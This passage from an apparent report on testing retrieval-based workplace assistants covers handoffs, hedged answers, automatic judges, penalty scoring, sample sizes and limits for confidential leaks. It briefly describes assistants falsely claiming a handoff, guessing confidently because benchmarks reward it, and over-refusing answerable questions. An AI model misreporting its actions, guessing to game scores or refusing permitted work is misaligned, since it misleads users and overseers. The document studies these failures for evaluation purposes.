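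Customer-service tests can also mark correct handoffs as failures. In Purwar and Choudhary's telecom tasks, an agent that finds a locked SIM card should transfer the customer to a person. Automatic judges sometimes passed this transfer and sometimes failed it, even with identical instructions and similar conversations. Adding the rule about locked SIM cards to the instructions resolved two cases but left three with split verdicts. Harder tasks need a handoff more often, so these errors affect their scores most.

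*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tests programs that check whether AI systems follow company policies, and includes an escalation task with 371 conversations. The task is hard because the programs must combine evidence from several messages. Such a program could help grade handoffs, but its accuracy wouldn't measure how often an assistant hands off the right cases.

A company can get better evidence by testing matched cases, such as the conflict between the handbook and the intranet with and without a note on which one prevails. The assistant should pass the case to the finance team only when the note is missing. The same method works for a policy with and without a replacement, or for a secretary with and without access to the annex.

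These tests should send cases to a trial queue and check that they arrive, because an assistant can write "I've passed this to the finance team" without doing so. The tests also need enough cases to estimate recall precisely. If an assistant correctly hands over 45 of 50 cases that need a person, its true recall could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

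## Grading responses and scoring the trade-off between answering and declining

An assistant that passes half its cases to the travel desk will make few mistakes, while one that answers everything will help more people but also mislead more. To choose between them, a company needs labels that describe what the assistant did in each response and a score that reflects how serious a wrong answer is.

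### Labels beyond right and wrong

Hedges, responses that acknowledge missing evidence but answer anyway, are hard to label. Khoeurn and colleagues asked MARO, their Korean policy assistant, for Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service, which isn't in the reports. MARO replied that the figure wasn't in the material, then described the city's subsidies for ordinary buses in 2019 and 2020. A reader could easily mistake those subsidies for the 2024 budget.

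A grader who can only choose between "answered" and "declined" has to count hedges as one or the other. That choice changed the results for 10 unanswerable and 90 answerable questions, shown here for the first of three runs:

| System | Unanswerable declined, hedges count as declining | Answerable declined, hedges count as declining | Unanswerable declined, hedges count as answers | Answerable declined, hedges count as answers |
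|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARO | 9 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| MARO with a check that can replace an answer with a refusal | 10 of 10 | 12 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 11 of 90 |
| Basic RAG | 10 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 18 of 90 |

If hedges count as declining, MARO makes one mistake on each kind of question and looks like the best system, but if they count as answers, it never declines. Labeling hedges separately avoids both distortions.

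The mix of questions also affected the ranking. On the 90 answerable questions, two simplified versions of MARO scored about 0.1 points higher than basic RAG for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 2. Over all 100 questions, they scored slightly lower, because basic RAG earned full marks for declining to answer the ten unanswerable ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a tester who reported only one average would have missed the change in ranking.

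A hedge is different from a partial answer, which answers the part of the question that the documents settle. If the documents contain no hotel limit, the response "I found no hotel limit, but meals are covered for five nights, so five should be fine" is a hedge and should fail.

Peng and colleagues give each response two labels. One records whether the system answered, declined or asked for clarification, and the other records whether that was acceptable for the type of request. Asking for clarification is acceptable when a request lacks a detail, but not when someone asks a text-only assistant for a photo, because the assistant should say that it can't supply one. Separate labels let a company change what it counts as acceptable without relabelling what each system did.

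### How well automatic judges match people

Four of the studies compared an automatic judge's labels with human ones:

| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | Abstention, premise denial or attempted answer | 96% of 70 responses |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Current answer, outdated answer or unclear | 92.5% of 200 responses |
| Peng and colleagues | Acceptable or unacceptable | 81.3–84.0% of 150 responses, for three judges |
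| Khoeurn and colleagues | Whether the system properly declined | 56% of 80 human ratings |

The percentages come from different tasks, and people also disagree when grading some of these tasks. The two people who labelled responses for Ahmed and colleagues initially agreed on 76% of them. A third person settled the other 48, and the 92.5% measures agreement with the settled labels (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 95.9%). In the Korean test, pairs of human reviewers gave the same correctness score 50.8% of the time, while the judge matched a reviewer 65.6% of the time. When people agree this rarely, the grading instructions need to be improved before they can be used to evaluate the judge.

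Agreement between two judge models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share a mistake. The judge used by Ahmed and colleagues agreed almost perfectly with a second judge on 840 medical responses (kappa 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). But it differed from people on 7.5% of the human-labelled sample. The three judges that graded accuracy for Thakur and colleagues ranked the systems almost identically, but their average scores differed by up to 12.1 percentage points.

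A model may also be biased when it checks its own work. On average, the models that wrote the *RefusalBench* cases favored their own, but Muhamed and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet approved only 75.7% of its own cases and 97.3% of the others. Because the direction of the bias varies between models, a tester can't correct for it with a fixed discount and should use judges from several model families.

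*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared commercial RAG products using the majority verdict of three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The judges were unanimous on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings. The task was easy, because each judge only had to compare a short factual answer with a reference. The study did not compare the verdicts with human ones. The third judge still mattered, because 12 grades had been decided by a tie-break while some votes were missing, and all 12 changed when those votes were added.

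The judge should see only what it needs to grade an answer. Khoeurn and colleagues had a judge grade the same 100 answers twice, with and without a record of MARO's final checking step. Five scores differed, and all five were higher with the record.

Even a good judge can badly overstate a rare problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses contain an unsupported claim, and the judge detects 95% of such claims but also flags 5% of the sound responses. It will flag 19 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980, so the measured rate is 6.8% when the true rate is 2%. If a human check supplies the judge's two error rates, the tester can correct the estimate:

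true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.068 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02. The human check needs enough examples of every label, including the rare ones, and the people checking should not see the judge's verdicts or the system names.

### When logs and fixed rules can replace a judge

A program can answer many questions from the logs, without a judge. It can check whether a restricted passage entered the prompt, whether a cited passage was among those supplied, and whether an escalated case reached the travel desk's queue.

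Fixed rules work well for grading when the system must reply in a set format. Muhamed and colleagues have models give one of six refusal codes, which a program can compare with the expected code. Liang and colleagues have their model put "I don't know" in a marked box. A program checks the box, and a second model judges only the explanation of what is missing.

A simple rule was also better than the judge at recognising refusals in the Korean test. It counted a response as a clean refusal if it contained a set phrase ("cannot be confirmed") and was shorter than 400 characters. The rule agreed with 67 of the 80 human ratings, while the judge agreed with 45. However, nobody checked how well the rule separated hedges from answers. The basic RAG system's prompt prescribed the phrase, so the rule could miss refusals by a system that words them differently. In the RGB test described at the start,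 ChatGPT often declined questions without using the prescribed sentence.

Rules can also fail unnoticed. In a trial run, Do Rosario and colleagues found that the program for recognising abstentions had stopped working, and that its fallback would have scored every abstention as a wrong answer. A tester can catch this by grading a few responses with known labels before each run.

A tester still needs a judge model or a person when the grade depends on what a reply means, such as whether it presents an outdated limit as current.

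### Four rates and the error–coverage curve

Once every response has a label, four rates describe how a system divides its questions between answering and declining:

- coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions
- error among answered questions = wrong answers ÷ questions answered
- correct-abstention rate = unanswerable questions declined ÷ all unanswerable questions
- over-refusal rate = answerable questions declined ÷ all answerable questions

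Suppose a company tests two assistants on 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions. The assistants may answer only from the documents, so any answer to an unanswerable question is wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right, wrong, declined | 570, 30, 200 | 722, 38, 40 |
| Unanswerable: answered, declined | 20, 180 | 100, 100 |
| Total right and wrong answers | 570 and 50 | 722 and 138 |
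| Coverage | 62% | 86% |
| Error among answered questions | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Correct-abstention rate | 90% | 50% |
| Over-refusal rate | 25% | 5% |

When they attempt an answerable question, both systems are right 95% of the time. They differ only in which questions they attempt.

If a system attaches a confidence to each answer, a tester can measure how it would perform at different levels of caution. The tester sorts the answers by confidence, keeps only the most confident ones, and then gradually lets in more. For a third system and another 1,000 questions, the results might be:

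| Most confident answers kept | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 196 | 4 | 2% |
| 400 | 40% | 384 | 16 | 4% |
| 600 | 60% | 552 | 48 | 8% |
| 800 | 80% | 680 | 120 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 700 | 300 | 30% |

A plot of the last column against coverage is called a risk–coverage curve. A company that tolerates an error rate of 4% can let this system answer 40% of the questions. Curves also allow fairer comparisons, because a tester can compare two systems at the same coverage. The table above gives only one point each for systems A and B, so it can't show whether B is worse or equally good but set to answer more readily.

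Thakur and colleagues compared abstention among models that attempted at least 95% of the answerable Minecraft questions. The highest correct-abstention rate was 21.0% without documents and 83.3% with one search. Three models trained to abstain did not improve on this trade-off.

The curve is useful only if the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models for their confidence, more than 73% of responses had the highest possible value, although only 40–69% were correct. A threshold cannot separate right from wrong answers among the many responses tied at that value.

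### How confident a system should be before answering

Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost c points and an abstention earn 0. If the probability that an answer is right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − c(1 − p)

This is greater than 0 when p(1 + c) > c, so the system should answer only when

p > c/(1 + c)

To choose c, a company can ask how many right answers it would give up to avoid one wrong answer. If a right answer saves an employee five minutes, and a wrong hotel limit leads to a rejected claim that takes twenty minutes to fix, c is 4. The assistant should then answer only when it is more than 80% sure. For a question about canteen opening hours, c might be 1, and for one about a medicine, it could be far higher than 9.

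Passing the case to a person changes the calculation. Suppose the person always resolves the case, which is worth 1 point, but their time costs h. Escalation then earns 1 − h, which beats abstaining as long as h is below 1. Answering is better than escalating when

p − c(1 − p) > 1 − h, which simplifies to p > 1 − h/(1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer instead of abstaining above | Answer instead of escalating above, if h = 0.5 |
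|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% |
| 9 | 90% | 95% |

The assistant is more cautious when a person is available, because declining then leads to something useful. But if nobody can settle the question, as with a limit the company hasn't set yet, escalating incurs the penalty h with no benefit, so the first threshold applies. The penalty h rises when the travel desk is busy.

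The same reasoning gives the best setting for the third system above. With c = 4, it scores 552 − 4 × 48 = 360 points when it answers 600 questions, the highest score of any row. The next 200 answers are right only 64% of the time, below the 80% threshold, so adding them lowers the score. With c = 1, the threshold is 50%, and the row with 800 answers scores highest.

These thresholds require calibrated confidence, meaning that about 90% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right. If only 60% of those answers are right, they will pass an 80% threshold when they shouldn't. A company can check calibration on its own test questions and set the confidence cut-off at the point where lowering it further would add answers whose measured accuracy is below c/(1 + c).

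### Different scores, different winners

System A scores 570 − 50c and system B scores 722 − 138c. They are equal when 152 = 88c, or c ≈ 1.7. B wins if a wrong answer costs less than that, and A wins if it costs more. Other published scoring methods also disagree about them:

| Score | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers ÷ all questions | 0.570 | 0.722 | B |
| Penalty of 1, averaged over all questions | 0.520 | 0.584 | B |
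| Penalty of 4, averaged over all questions | 0.370 | 0.170 | A |
| 0.7 × accuracy on answerable + 0.3 × acceptable responses to unanswerable | 0.769 | 0.782 | B |
| Balanced F1 | 0.811 | 0.776 | A |

The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 come from Peng and colleagues, who advise users to choose their own. Equal weights would make A the winner. Balanced F1, from Thakur and colleagues, depends only on which questions a system attempts. If a is the share of answerable questions attempted and r is the correct-abstention rate, then

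P = a ÷ (a + 1 − r) and balanced F1 = 2Pa ÷ (P + a)

P is the share of attempts that would fall on answerable questions if answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common. This keeps the mix of questions in the test set from affecting the score, but P doesn't measure whether the attempted answers are right.

With a penalty score, the mix matters a great deal. If A and B keep the same rates on each kind of question, the cost at which they tie depends on how many questions are unanswerable:

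| Unanswerable questions | A wins if a wrong answer costs more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1 |
| 10% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0.5 |

Suppose a wrong answer loses 4 points. System A scores higher on a test set where 20% of the questions are unanswerable, but system B would be the better choice for a company where only 5% of employees' questions are. A tester should therefore estimate the share of unanswerable questions from real use and reweight the results to match, since the share in a test set is often far higher or lower.

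### Whether scoring without penalties rewards guessing

Under ordinary accuracy, c and the threshold are both 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is why models keep making confident false statements. Developers tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, where a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The argument also applies to RAG, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search fails to settle the question.

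They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the earlier formula solved for c, and it gives a penalty of 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. They want the main benchmarks to adopt the change, because a few separate tests for false statements would have little influence while the popular benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

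*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a RAG benchmark of 4,409 questions that penalizes wrong answers. A perfect answer earns 1 point, a useful answer with minor errors 0.5, a missing answer 0 and an incorrect one −1. Because an incorrect answer loses as much as a perfect one earns, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. That threshold is low for a question about expenses and much too low for one about a medicine.

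*CRAG* also counts abstentions, clarifying questions and system crashes as missing answers. An assistant that asks which office the employee works in, and would then give the right limit, scores no higher than one that returns an empty reply. A company should instead score the finished exchange, with a small deduction for the user's time. The evaluation by do Rosario and colleagues leaves crashes out of the scores and reports them separately, so that an unreliable connection isn't mistaken for caution.

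An experiment by Liang and colleagues supports the argument about incentives. Their model abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable test questions when such questions were left out of its training, compared with 68.1% for the version trained with them. It also answered more of the answerable questions correctly (67.5% against 57.2%), so a benchmark with only answerable questions would rank it higher. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to guess instead of abstaining, but not how much of the guessing by today's commercial models comes from benchmark scores.

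*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to human preferences as another source of the incentive to guess. Developers often train models with a reward model, which learns from people's ratings of responses, and people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Training on those preferences would still favor guessing even if every benchmark penalized it.

Others want models to report their confidence instead of only choosing whether to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a reward that combines correctness with a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.81, and one given with 20% confidence only 0.04, so the model has an incentive to state its confidence honestly. A company can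 then apply a different confidence threshold to each type of question without retraining the model.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, since some errors are much worse than others and a system can also express doubt by asking a question or leaving out a detail. They still consider three categories better than two.

Researchers also disagree about whether to tell the system the penalty. Kalai and colleagues argue for telling it, because without a stated threshold no single system can be best for every level of caution. Do Rosario and colleagues kept the penalty out of the prompt to measure how each product behaves as sold. A company buying a finished product should do the same and choose the penalty itself. A developer who can change the prompt should state the threshold and check that the system follows it.

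The product comparison used 1,000 general-knowledge questions and a collection that lacked the answers to 18 of them:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| 9 | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 |

Gemini leads on ordinary accuracy because it answered nearly every question. The 18 uncovered questions were each asked three times, and Gemini answered 53 of those 54 times. It comes last when the penalty is 9. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product doesn't lead in any row.

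The answer-source rule causes part of this reordering. Of Gemini's 53 answers to the uncovered questions, 33 were factually right, but those 33 counted as wrong at any penalty above 0 because the documents didn't support them. If all the products' factually right answers to these questions counted as right, Gemini would lead at a penalty of 1 and stay ahead of CustomGPT.ai at a penalty of 9. OpenAI would still lead at a penalty of 4 or 9. A tester has to settle the answer-source rule before comparing penalties.

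### How many cases a test needs

A result of 18 correct responses out of 20 looks like 90%, but it is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 97%. This range is a 95% Wilson interval, a standard method that works for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If s is the measured share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, the limits are

[s + z²/(2n) ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

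With 180 out of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 93%. The Korean test has only ten unanswerable questions, so its ranges are much wider. Basic RAG's ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 72%, and MARO's zero out of ten with one as high as 28%.

Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. According to Do Rosario and colleagues, CustomGPT.ai answered 16.7% of the attempts at uncovered questions, with an interval of 9.0% to 28.7% based on 54 trials, but those trials cover only 18 questions. When counted by question, it answered 3 of 18, and the interval widens to about 6% to 39%. OpenAI answered 4 of the 18, so 18 questions are too few to distinguish the two, though they are enough to show that Gemini almost never declined.

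Tests still need to be repeated, because one run can mislead. MARO scored 0.150 points higher than basic RAG for correctness in the first run, but the gap was 0.000 in the second and 0.030 in the third. Khoeurn and colleagues recommend running each system at least three times on the same questions. The tester averages the difference between the systems across runs for each question, then averages over questions. To estimate the margin of error, a program can resample the questions with replacement thousands of times and record how much the average difference varies.

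Detecting rare failures takes far more test cases. If a system leaks restricted text in 1% of trials, the chance of seeing no leak in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 trials without a leak can rule out a leak rate much above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without one.

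The trials must also resemble the cases that matter. Three hundred versions of the hotel question, all asked by an engineer about one annex, would show little about how the system handles questions about salary letters or questions from someone whose access has just been revoked.

### A separate limit for leaks

A penalty score lets gains on some questions offset losses on others. That is reasonable for hotel questions, where many right answers may make up for a few wrong ones. But if leaks went into the same average with a penalty of 4 points each, an assistant that disclosed ten confidential documents could offset them with 40 more right answers about travel, even though those answers would not help the people whose salaries it disclosed.

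A larger penalty for leaks doesn't solve this. The harm from a leak ranges from almost nothing to a lawsuit, so any single penalty would be arbitrary. An average over ordinary questions also understates the danger from someone who repeatedly tries to extract restricted information. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts is about 63%.

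A company should therefore set a limit for leaks and compare other scores, such as the rates of right, wrong and missing answers, only among systems that meet it. A system with a confirmed leak fails until someone has found and fixed the cause, however well it answers. Trials without a leak can rule out only fairly common leaks, so the company should also compare the assembled prompts, as described earlier.

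The limit needs a counterpart for permitted requests, or a system could pass by refusing everything.
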